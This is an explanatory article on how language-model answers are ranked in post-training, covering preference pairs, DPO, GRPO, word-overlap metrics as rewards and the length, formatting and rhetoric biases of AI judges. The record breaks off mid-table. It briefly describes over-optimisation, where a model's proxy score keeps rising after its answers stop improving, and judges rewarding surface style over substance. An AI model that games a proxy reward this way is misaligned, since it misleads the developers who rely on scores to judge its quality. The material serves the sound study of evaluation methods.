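# Ranking open-ended model answers with imperfect metrics, AI judges and preference data

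## How does ranking answers train a language model?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each token from a probability distribution over what could come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers fit that distribution to a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and much of post-training relies on ranking. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, a person or a program decides which are better, and an algorithm adjusts the model to give more answers like those.

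Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training into three kinds. In instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems and a program marks each attempt. In reinforcement learning generally, the model acts, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned higher numbers. The kinds a developer can use depend heavily on the prompt.

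### Verifiable and open-ended answers

The answer to the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" is 408, and a few lines of code can compare the model's final number with 408. An answer like this is verifiable, meaning that a rule, a test or a reference can mark it right or wrong. The program or model that does the marking is called a verifier. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) both define the reward for these prompts as 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. A curt answer and a chatty one therefore both earn 1 if they end in 408, while a well-explained answer that ends in 406 earns 0.

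Suppose someone writes, "I have to tell my brother, by letter, that I won't lend him money again. How should I put it?" Dozens of different replies could serve this person well. The answer is open-ended because there is no reference answer and no rule that separates good replies from bad ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story. Its creativity, pace and plot matter to readers but are hard to verify. Lambert's example is judging which of two chatbots wrote the better short poem about an optimistic goldfish.

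Many prompts combine requirements that a program can check with qualities that someone has to judge. If a user asks for a poem about goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a program can check the first letters, but the quality of the poem is a matter of judgement.

Open-ended prompts, unlike arithmetic, therefore need a judgement of quality. That judgement is usually a comparison, partly because the quality of a letter, for example, has no natural unit. Comparison is also practical because, as Lambert observes, people and AI models alike find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

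### One preference pair, from prompt to loss

Suppose the model answers the question about the brother twice. Answer A, in four plain sentences, advises refusing in the first line, giving one reason, apologising at most once, and closing with something unrelated to money. Answer B gives the same advice under three headings, with bullet points and a sympathetic opening. A rater reads both and picks B.

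The prompt, the two answers and the label marking B as better make up a preference pair. Researchers call the better answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". These terms are relative, so both answers may be poor or both excellent.

Raters often supply more detail than a bare choice. In the 40,476-sample dataset that Wang and colleagues released, three to five annotators judged each pair of responses. Each annotator chose one of seven options (three strengths of preference in either direction, or a verdict that neither response was valid) and wrote a justification of one or two sentences. For each sample, the researchers kept the three annotations that agreed most and averaged them into one score, discarding the sample if even those three diverged widely. Most of this detail never reaches the model because, according to Lambert, common practice is to reduce a graded preference to "chosen"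 and "rejected".

To turn a label into a training signal, developers need a formula that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to estimate the strength of sports teams from match results. It assigns each answer a number, its reward *r*, and makes the probability that A beats B depend only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

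Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If B has a reward of 1.5 and A has a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the probability that B wins is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

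Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. With the rewards above, the loss for our pair is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rewards were swapped, the formula would give B's victory a probability of only 0.27, and the loss would be 1.31. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one's.

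This loss doesn't record why the rater picked B. The sympathetic opening may have been better advice for someone dreading the letter, or the headings may just have looked thorough. The loss credits everything that sets B apart from A, including surface features such as wording, length, formatting and tone, which can change while the answer's content stays the same.

### Three uses of a ranking

The most established use of preference pairs is to fit a reward model, a model that gives any answer a score. Developers typically start from a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number after the last token, and train it on many pairs with the loss just described. Reinforcement learning then takes over. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and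 colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, π_θ the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. The price has a purpose. The reward model learned from answers of a certain kind, and its scores become less reliable as the language model drifts towards answers of other kinds. The penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

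*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to one prompt (64 in that paper) and scores each answer. It then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers that scored above the group's mean more likely and those below it less likely, so a score's effect depends on how it compares with the scores of the other answers to the same prompt.

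Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above, which has an exact solution: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(*r*/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

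The rescaling term *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer, which is very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the probabilities of the chosen answer *y_c* and the rejected answer *y_r* under the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

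Each term in the brackets is an implicit reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since training began. At the first step the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted probability that B wins is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, answer B is about 7.4 times as likely as before and answer A about one-twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are now 0.2 for B and −0.3 for A. The difference of 0.5 raises the predicted probability that B wins to 0.62 and lowers the loss to 0.47.

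The changed model is more likely to give answer B to this prompt and, to the extent that the training generalises, answers resembling B to other prompts. Rafailov and colleagues show from the gradient of the loss that each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger push when the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward.

However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Suppose B had become about 150 times less likely and A about 22,000 times less likely. The difference would still be 0.5 and the loss would still be 0.47. Lambert describes DPO runs in which both probabilities fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that appeared in no pair. How much harm this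 does is still unclear.

The remaining use of a ranking, best-of-n sampling, involves no training. The model produces *n* answers to a prompt, a scorer (often a reward model) rates them, and the user receives only the one with the highest score. If the scorer mistakenly favours a bad answer, the user receives that answer. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful implementations of rejection sampling have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

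### Where the rankings come from

All of these methods take the ranking as given. Developers want to rank open-ended answers by how well each would serve the person who asked, but they can't measure that directly, so they use a proxy, which is a measurable score that stands in for it. Rankings come from four main sources, and each is only a proxy, but for a different reason.

- A text metric computes how closely an answer resembles a reference text, for example by counting shared words. The reference is only one of many good letters to the brother, so the metric rewards resemblance to that letter.
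- An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers. Its verdict is one more model output, with errors of its own. Wang and colleagues put GPT-4, the judge behind several widely used preference datasets, at 86.0% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a scorer picks the better of two answers. They also point out that GPT-4 had itself helped to settle the "correct" choice for some of that test's prompts. Judges have improved since GPT-4, but on open-ended prompts the difficulty of finding an independent answer key remains.
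- A reward model predicts which answer the raters behind its training data would have picked. It inherits their mistakes and adds its own, above all on answers unlike those it learned from.
- A human rater comes closest to the real thing, but the rater is not the person who has to send the letter, and does not find out how the brother took it. Lambert adds that raters' preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, and that the way an interface displays the options influences the choice.

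The sources are also used to train and test one another. A reward model may be trained on labels from humans or an AI judge, and developers may use an AI judge to test the reward model. Some pairs are labelled without any judgement of the texts. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion, so the label records which model wrote the text. It is reasonable to assume that the larger model's answers are better on average, but the label can be wrong for any particular pair.

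Lambert offers a rule of thumb for choosing between people and AI judges, which is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Random errors (noise) tend to average out over many thousands of pairs, but errors in a consistent direction (bias) do not. The rule doesn't always hold, because most human raters may share a bias, such as a liking for headings, that hiring more of them would not remove.

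A consistent error also matters more the harder a developer optimises against the proxy, because the model's score can keep rising after its answers have stopped improving (over-optimisation). A developer who trusts the verifier on arithmetic but trusts none of the four sources on letters to brothers could therefore rank only the arithmetic answers. Leaving the letters unranked differs from recording a tie, which would mean judging them equally good.

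If the ranking of open-ended answers cannot be trusted, it is not obvious that giving no ranking is better. An unranked letter cannot train the model to prefer headings, but it cannot train the model to give better advice either. The same parameters also produce both the arithmetic and the letters, so training on one can change the other.

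## Do word-overlap and similarity metrics track the meaning of an open-ended answer?

Word-overlap and similarity metrics track meaning loosely. Their scores rise as an answer and its reference share more words or as the numerical representations of the two get closer. This is enough to separate an answer about the right subject from an answer about something else, but it is much less useful for deciding which of two answers on the right subject is correct, or better. Researchers disagree about whether such a rough signal is good enough to train on, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 support different conclusions.

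### How the metrics work

Suppose the reference is "The bridge closed because inspectors found cracks". The answer "The bridge stayed open because inspectors found no cracks" contradicts it, while "It was shut after an inspection turned up fractures" correctly paraphrases it.

ROUGE, a metric designed for summaries, counts n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that the answer and the reference share. ROUGE-1 counts single words. Precision *P* is the number of shared words divided by the length of the answer, and recall *R* is the same number divided by the length of the reference. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a study of automated peer review, gives the version in common use, which combines the two in a harmonic mean:

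$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The false answer shares six words with the reference (the, bridge, because, inspectors, found, cracks). It has nine words and the reference has seven, so precision is 6/9, recall is 6/7 and the F1 score is 0.75. The correct paraphrase shares no words with the reference, so its F1 score is 0.

Matching longer sequences doesn't solve the problem. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and the false answer still shares three pairs and scores 0.43. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. All six shared words are in that sequence, so the score is 0.75 again.

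BLEU comes from machine translation and relies on precision:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here *p_n* is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference, *c* is the length of the answer and *r* the length of the reference. An n-gram is counted at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating "bridge" adds no matches. *BP* is a brevity penalty, which penalizes short answers as recall does in ROUGE. The fragment "the bridge closed" has perfect precision because every word, pair and triple in it occurs in the reference, but it has only three words to the reference's seven, so the penalty cuts its score to 0.26.

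For the false answer, *p*₁ is 6/9, *p*₂ is 3/8, *p*₃ is 1/7 and *p*₄ is 0. A version of BLEU that uses only single words and pairs gives it √(6/9 × 3/8), or 0.5. The full version gives it 0 because the formula multiplies all four precisions together. Implementations for short texts usually add a small smoothing term to avoid this. The paraphrase scores 0 in both versions because its *p*₁ is 0. A second reference could help, because BLEU counts an n-gram that occurs in any of the references. If the references also included "it was shut after cracks turned up", most of the paraphrase's words would count.

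BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A pretrained language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. Tokens with related uses tend to get similar embeddings. For each token in the answer *y*, the metric takes the most similar token in the reference *z*, as measured by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and averages the results. It then does the same in the other direction:

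$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\cos(y_j, z_i), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\cos(y_j, z_i)$$

BERTScore F1 is the harmonic mean of *P* and *R*. In the bridge example, it raises the paraphrase's score because "shut" can now match "closed" and "fractures" can match "cracks". It may not lower the false answer's score much, because that answer still repeats six words of the reference. "Open" and "closed" also tend to have similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences, and the "no" that reverses the meaning is only one of the nine tokens being averaged.

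*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tested for this kind of weakness on news stories, legislation and biomedical papers. Under its test, a good metric should rate a copy with typing errors as closest to the original, then a summary, then a copy with altered meaning (through shuffled words, for example). On a scale from 0 to 1, five embedding models scored between 0.01 and 0.32, and ROUGE scored 0.18. The test is harsh, since shuffling the sentences of a news story leaves most of its facts in place. Still, the results show that embeddings don't guarantee that a change of meaning will lower the similarity score more than a change of spelling.

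### What the scores detect on real questions

*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how several metrics behave on answers that, as in a real evaluation, were not written to fool them. It started with 15,000 questions that people posted to Reddit's r/AskReddit forum in September 2025, after the training data of every tested model ended. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered each question in under 50 words. The researchers dropped every question that any model declined to answer, which left 11,528. The references were other users' direct replies, with a median of 14 per question.

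The researchers also scored each set of replies against an answer to a different question. This mismatched answer has the usual length and style but the wrong content, so its score shows how high a metric can go on fluent English alone. On BERTScore, the mismatched answers averaged a raw F1 of 84.3%, while the real answers ranged from 85.3% to 86.6%. A raw score of 86% is therefore little evidence that a model agreed closely with the community.

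A common remedy is to subtract a baseline and stretch the scale. The real answers then score 19.8% to 26.6%, and the mismatched ones 13.8%. These numbers are easier to read, but stretching the scale multiplies every difference by about 5.5, including those due only to noise.

Cosine similarity between embeddings of whole texts did far better at detecting relevant content. Real answers scored about 29% and mismatched ones 4.7%, a gap of roughly two standard deviations. But it gave all five models nearly the same score, with every difference below 0.1 standard deviations. BERTScore precision separated the models by up to 0.63 standard deviations, but it ranked them essentially by average answer length, shortest first. When Krishnappa and colleagues controlled for length, the largest difference fell to 0.09. One metric, MoverScore, kept a moderate separation of 0.34 under the same control, but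 it was only modestly good at detecting relevant content.

This doesn't prove that cosine similarity misses real differences in quality, because the five models are of similar size and may be about equally good. Three AI judges also separated them only weakly, and the researchers collected no human ratings of quality. But a developer who picked BERTScore precision because it seemed to tell the models apart would mostly have been measuring how short the answers were.

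Another part of SAGE tests metrics against human judgements, using 64,832 comparisons in which people chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Goel and colleagues predicted that people would choose whichever summary was more similar to the post. This prediction was right 58.0% of the time when they measured similarity with ROUGE, compared with 50% for chance. The best embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, reached 71.4%.

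Even the Levenshtein ratio, which depends on how many single-character edits turn one text into the other, did better than ROUGE, at 61.1%. Because a summary is much shorter than the post, that ratio probably rises with the summary's length, so some of its success may come from people preferring longer summaries. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ROUGE, which people normally use to compare a summary with a reference summary, not with the source. The test did not include BERTScore.

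### Two studies of metrics as training rewards

Researchers tried training on word overlap long before chatbots. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts how translation, captioning and summarisation systems of the 2010s learned to produce broken language that scored well, and how metrics based on meaning reduced the problem. (OpenAI researchers who optimised summaries for ROUGE in 2020 also found that quality soon stopped rising.)

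Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) revisited the question with modern models in *BLEUBERI*, starting with about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers and pick the better one. BLEU with five model-written references agreed with the users' choices 74.2% of the time. Two strong reward models agreed 76.7% and 77.6% of the time, although the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger model. Always picking the longer answer agreed 65.1% of the time, so BLEU beat that baseline by about 9 points and the reward models beat it by about 12.

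BLEU can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, as in one example where a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The reference contained "6.1 billion" and a heading for each language. The response that gave the right figure in both languages scored 0.18, and the one with wrong figures scored 0.10. Counting matching strings is a reasonable way to check an answer when its content depends on a few exact strings.

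Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. They trained the 7- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models, which had only been pretrained, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which was first given a short round of instruction fine-tuning. From a pool of 50,000 prompts that leaned towards writing tasks, they trained on the 5,000 where the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Humans had written 45.2% of the pool's references and models such as ChatGPT had written the rest, so the main result is not about purely synthetic references.

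GPT-4.1-mini graded the trained models on four benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the training reward and to 45.9 with a reward model. Random rewards gave 35.3, so the gain did not come from GRPO alone. On one benchmark's creative tasks, which have many acceptable answers, BLEU training scored 66.7 and reward-model training 67.2. BLEU also ran up to 48 times as fast as the reward model.

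The human evidence is more limited. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward-model answer in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second co-author preferred the reward-model answer outright in 47.5% of cases.

A month later, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable verdict on reference metrics in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. Yapei Chang, the lead author of BLEUBERI, also worked on this paper. The team introduced PrefBERT, a small evaluator with 150 million parameters that reads a reference and an answer and predicts a quality rating. They trained it on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5. They also used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models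 of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, with ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT or a conventional reward model as the reward.

The prompts came from three collections of long-form answers. ELI5 contains questions and replies from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, Alpaca has instructions with answers by an older OpenAI model, and LongForm pairs existing documents with instructions that a model wrote to fit them. GPT-4 graded the models' answers from 1 to 5. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 3.59 before this training. Training with PrefBERT raised its score to 3.98, while training with BERTScore lowered it to 3.49 and training with ROUGE-L lowered it to 3.37. The smaller model's score fell further, from 3.21 to 2.47 with BERTScore and to 2.62 with ROUGE-L.

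Li and colleagues observed that the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training, and they suggest that the signal was too weak. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a narrow range is not a problem in itself, but the rescaling also magnifies meaningless differences. If four answers differ in ROUGE-L only because of incidental wording, GRPO still pushes the model towards the wording that happened to match the reference answer.

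### What explains the disagreement?

The follow-up *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps narrow down the explanations. It trained Qwen2.5 base models on BLEU, with references from GPT-4o-mini. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score over five benchmarks from 11.6 to 31.6, but training with a reward model raised it to 37.3. The table compares the three studies. Scores are comparable only within a row, and "imitation" means fine-tuning on the references themselves.

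| Study and starting model | Graded by | Before | Imitation | Metric as reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B base | GPT-4.1-mini | 34.3 | 45.8 | BLEU 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B base | GPT-4.1-mini | 30.1 | 37.7 | BLEU 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Chang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 29.1 | 32.1 | BLEU 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B base | Five benchmarks | 11.6 | 36.3 | BLEU 31.6 | 37.3 |
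| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GPT-4 | 3.59 | 2.59 | ROUGE-L 3.37, BERTScore 3.49 | 3.99 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Four of the authors | 3.21 | 1.93 | ROUGE-L 3.31, BERTScore 3.23 | 2.55 |

For Chang and colleagues, the imitation column shows runs with as many training steps as GRPO. The paper's main comparison uses shorter imitation runs, in which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 40.0, and BLEU looks more impressive there. The models could evidently have gained much of what they learned from training with BLEU by imitating the references instead.

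**The quality of the references** explains part of the disagreement. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training the 3-billion-parameter model to imitate the references lowered its grade by a full point. By GPT-4's standard, the references were therefore worse than what the model could already write, and the researchers describe many ELI5 answers as possibly poor or wrong. Rewarding resemblance to such references pushes the model toward worse answers. But PrefBERT compared answers with the same references, and its model improved. Jiang and colleagues' references were good enough for imitation to reach 36.3, and BLEU still fell short of that. Poor references can explain why a model ends up worse than it started, but not the whole gap between a metric and a trained evaluator.

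A strong model doesn't necessarily write the best references. Chang and colleagues repeated their experiment on 1,000 prompts with references from different writers. The trained model averaged 34.6 with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely above the base model's 34.3, but 41.9 with references from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is most likely because of length. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 300, while training capped the model's answers at 512. An answer much shorter than its reference incurs the brevity penalty, however good it is.

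**The number of references** mattered less in training than in the Chatbot Arena comparison, where extra references brought BLEU closer to users' choices. Training on the same 1,000 prompts gave 44.2 with five references and 45.3 with the single references from the original dataset.

**The task** is not an obvious explanation if it means only that one study used long answers. The BLEU-trained 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark answers averaged 686 tokens, considerably longer than the roughly 180 words that Li and colleagues' metric-trained models produced. The model's ability at the start of training seems more important. A base model often fails to address the request. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for headlines about bio-energy and the base model produced Python code about fruit. Any metric that can detect relevant content will score an answer containing headlines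 higher, and RECOM suggests that these metrics are best at detecting relevant content.

An instruct model has already been post-trained by its developer and rarely goes off topic. If it writes eight replies about refusing a loan to a brother, all eight will mention the brother and the money. Words that all eight share with the reference cannot affect how the metric ranks them against each other. The ranking then depends on the remaining overlap, which is largely phrasing, length and layout.

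BLEUBERI's results with different sets of prompts fit this account. Training with BLEU on the 1,000 prompts where the base model's answers had matched the references least gave a score of 45.3. Training on 1,000 random prompts gave 40.7, and training on the prompts where the answers already matched best gave 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. Jiang and colleagues drew their 10,000 prompts at random, which may be one reason BLEU did worse against the reward model in their experiments. Like Li and colleagues, they were also proposing their own reward, so neither group had much reason to tune the metrics it used for comparison.

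How far apart the models score depends on who grades them, and for one reward the result reverses. GPT-4 gave the version of Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model trained with a reward model 3.99, the highest grade of any version they trained. Four of the paper's authors, who graded answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names, gave it 2.55, apparently because its answers averaged 710 words, compared with 258 for the version trained with PrefBERT. They also graded the ROUGE-L version slightly above the untrained model, while GPT-4 graded it below. The evidence that training on ROUGE does harm therefore depends on GPT-4's grades.

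PrefBERT beat both metrics under either evaluator, though the size of its lead with the human graders is uncertain. The paper reports overall scores of 3.36 for PrefBERT and 3.31 for ROUGE-L, but 3.36 is lower than PrefBERT's score on each of the three datasets, so the table contains an error. Plain averages of the dataset scores are 3.55 and 3.20. Some of that lead may come from formatting. The model trained with PrefBERT used structured formatting such as headings or lists in 81% of its answers, compared with 29% for the untrained model and 22% for the model trained with ROUGE-L, and the graders often remarked on how readable the structured answers were.

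Jiang and colleagues' results also depend on how answers are graded. BLEU trailed the reward model by 12.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 9.4 on Arena-Hard, both of which use an AI judge to pick the better answer. It trailed by only 3.7 points on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether an answer followed explicit instructions. Training with the reward model may have improved qualities that IFEval doesn't measure, or it may have produced a style that AI judges prefer.

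The best reward in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, at 39.8, was also a form of word overlap. A language model picks keywords that carry the reference's main points, about 15% of the reference's words, and the content reward measures how many of them the answer contains in the same order. If the keywords for the bridge sentence were "closed" and "cracks", the false answer would score 0.5 instead of ROUGE's 0.75. The correct paraphrase would still score 0. Using up to three references makes such misses less likely but still possible. The other half of the reward compares properties such as length and formatting with the reference's, so the method deliberately rewards surface features.

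On this evidence, a developer could reasonably use BLEU, with references of suitable length, to train a base model to answer the question it was asked. There is much less support for using BLEU to rank answers from a model that already does this. None of the three studies ran the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train an instruct model on BLEU with strong references and have people grade its answers.

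## What do AI judges and human raters reward besides content?

AI judges and human raters both reward length, formatting and tone, though how much they do so varies greatly from judge to judge. Unlike a metric such as BLEU, a judge can recognise a good answer that shares no words with any reference. But because it reads the whole answer, headings and confident phrasing can also sway its verdict. In some experiments, long answers with factual errors beat short answers without any.

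### How a judge works and how researchers isolate a bias

A pointwise judge reads one answer at a time and scores it, often on several criteria. A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one or declares a tie. Developers can use pairwise verdicts directly as preference pairs. With pointwise scores, they first have to compare the scores, and two answers may score the same.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used a typical pairwise set-up. The judge received a question and two answers labelled A and B, and returned a verdict of A, B or tie with its reasoning. Judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so developers often run the comparison again with the answers swapped. They keep the verdict if the two runs agree and otherwise record a tie.

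*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes the longer procedure used by Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular chatbot benchmark. For each of 500 prompts, the judge first writes its own answer. It then compares the tested model's answer with a fixed baseline model's on a five-point scale, once in each order. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these 1,000 judgements into the tested model's score.

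To find out whether a judge rewards form, researchers write the same content in two forms and count how often the judge prefers one of them. Soumik used 50 questions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two versions of each answer, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. If only the content counted, every pair would be a tie. The bias score is

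$$b = P(\text{judge picks Markdown}) - P(\text{judge picks prose})$$

A judge that preferred Markdown in 80 of 100 comparisons, preferred prose in 10 and declared a tie in 10 would score 0.7. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a preference for whichever answer came first could not be mistaken for a preference for Markdown.

### Formatting and length

Soumik tested five judges between April and June 2025. The table also shows how the judges handled length and how often they chose correctly on LLMBar, a set of comparisons in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

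| Judge | Bias towards Markdown | Bias towards the longer answer (filler) | Picks the complete answer over a cut one | Correct on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% | 73.4% |

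Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown. If there were no ties, a score of 0.76 would mean the judge picked Markdown 88% of the time.

Longer answers often contain more information, so checking whether a judge rewards length itself takes two tests. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, elaborating without adding new facts. In the second, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer versions were more complete. A judge that rewards only length would pick the longer text in both tests, while one that rewards content would pick it only in the second.

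All five judges nearly always identified the complete answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o also gave no credit for filler. The two Gemini models and Llama rewarded filler in answers that were already complete, although they can evidently detect when something is missing.

The padding test is flawed because 16 of the 50 "expanded" answers came out shorter than the originals. Soumik counted preferences by actual length, so the counts are correct, but in those 16 pairs the longer answer was the original. A single independent researcher also ran the study with small samples, so the differences between judges are more reliable than the exact values.

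### Hype and confidence

Presentation includes rhetoric as well as layout. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 research ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and used DeepSeek-V3 to prepare 15 versions of each. Nine versions keep the content. They include the original, a paraphrase, a version without rhetoric, and versions that are wordier, more visionary, more confident, or more insistent on novelty or practical value. The other six change the content, for example by removing the support for a claim or adding a flaw in the logic.

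Judges scored each version separately for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. The researchers' Style Bias Index is the average gap between the score of a restyled idea and the score of its paraphrase:

$$\text{SBI} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,J(\text{restyled}) - J(\text{paraphrase})\,\big|$$

(The published formula also subtracts the plain version's score from both terms, but the two subtractions cancel.) Four general-purpose judges averaged 0.566 points across three settings that gave them different amounts of background literature. Because the index uses an absolute value, random variation in a judge's scores also raises it, so some of the 0.566 is probably noise rather than a consistent reward for style.

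Small shifts in score can still matter when a developer keeps only the best candidates. When the researchers ranked all 600 ideas, restyling changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30.

The restyling also changed the content of some ideas. Two annotators checked a sample of the restyled ideas and found that about 93% kept the same substance (the paper's text and table give slightly different figures). The share was 87.5% for the version that combined visionary language with claims of novelty and practical value, and the other 12.5% may have deserved a different score.

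A judge that gives every idea the same score has an index of zero, so a low index alone does not make a good judge. OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned to review scientific papers, came close to this. When given a fixed set of background papers, it had an index of 0.078 but never scored a better idea above a worse one. Ji and colleagues therefore measured how often a judge gave the version with stronger substance a strictly higher score. The four general-purpose judges did so 50.4% of the time. A ranking built on their scores would miss about half of the real differences, though the judges were not necessarily guessing, because equal scores count as failures.

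### When form competes with content

Some experiments set form against content, so that a judge can reward one only at the expense of the other. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023; published at a computational-linguistics conference in 2025), GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct, some contained planted factual errors, and others had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. The researchers edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions.

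Showing every pair of answers in both orders produced 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers judged them all, and 20 annotators with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Elo follows the same logic as Bradley-Terry. A lead of 110 points means an expected win rate of about 65%.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
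|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, half the length | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

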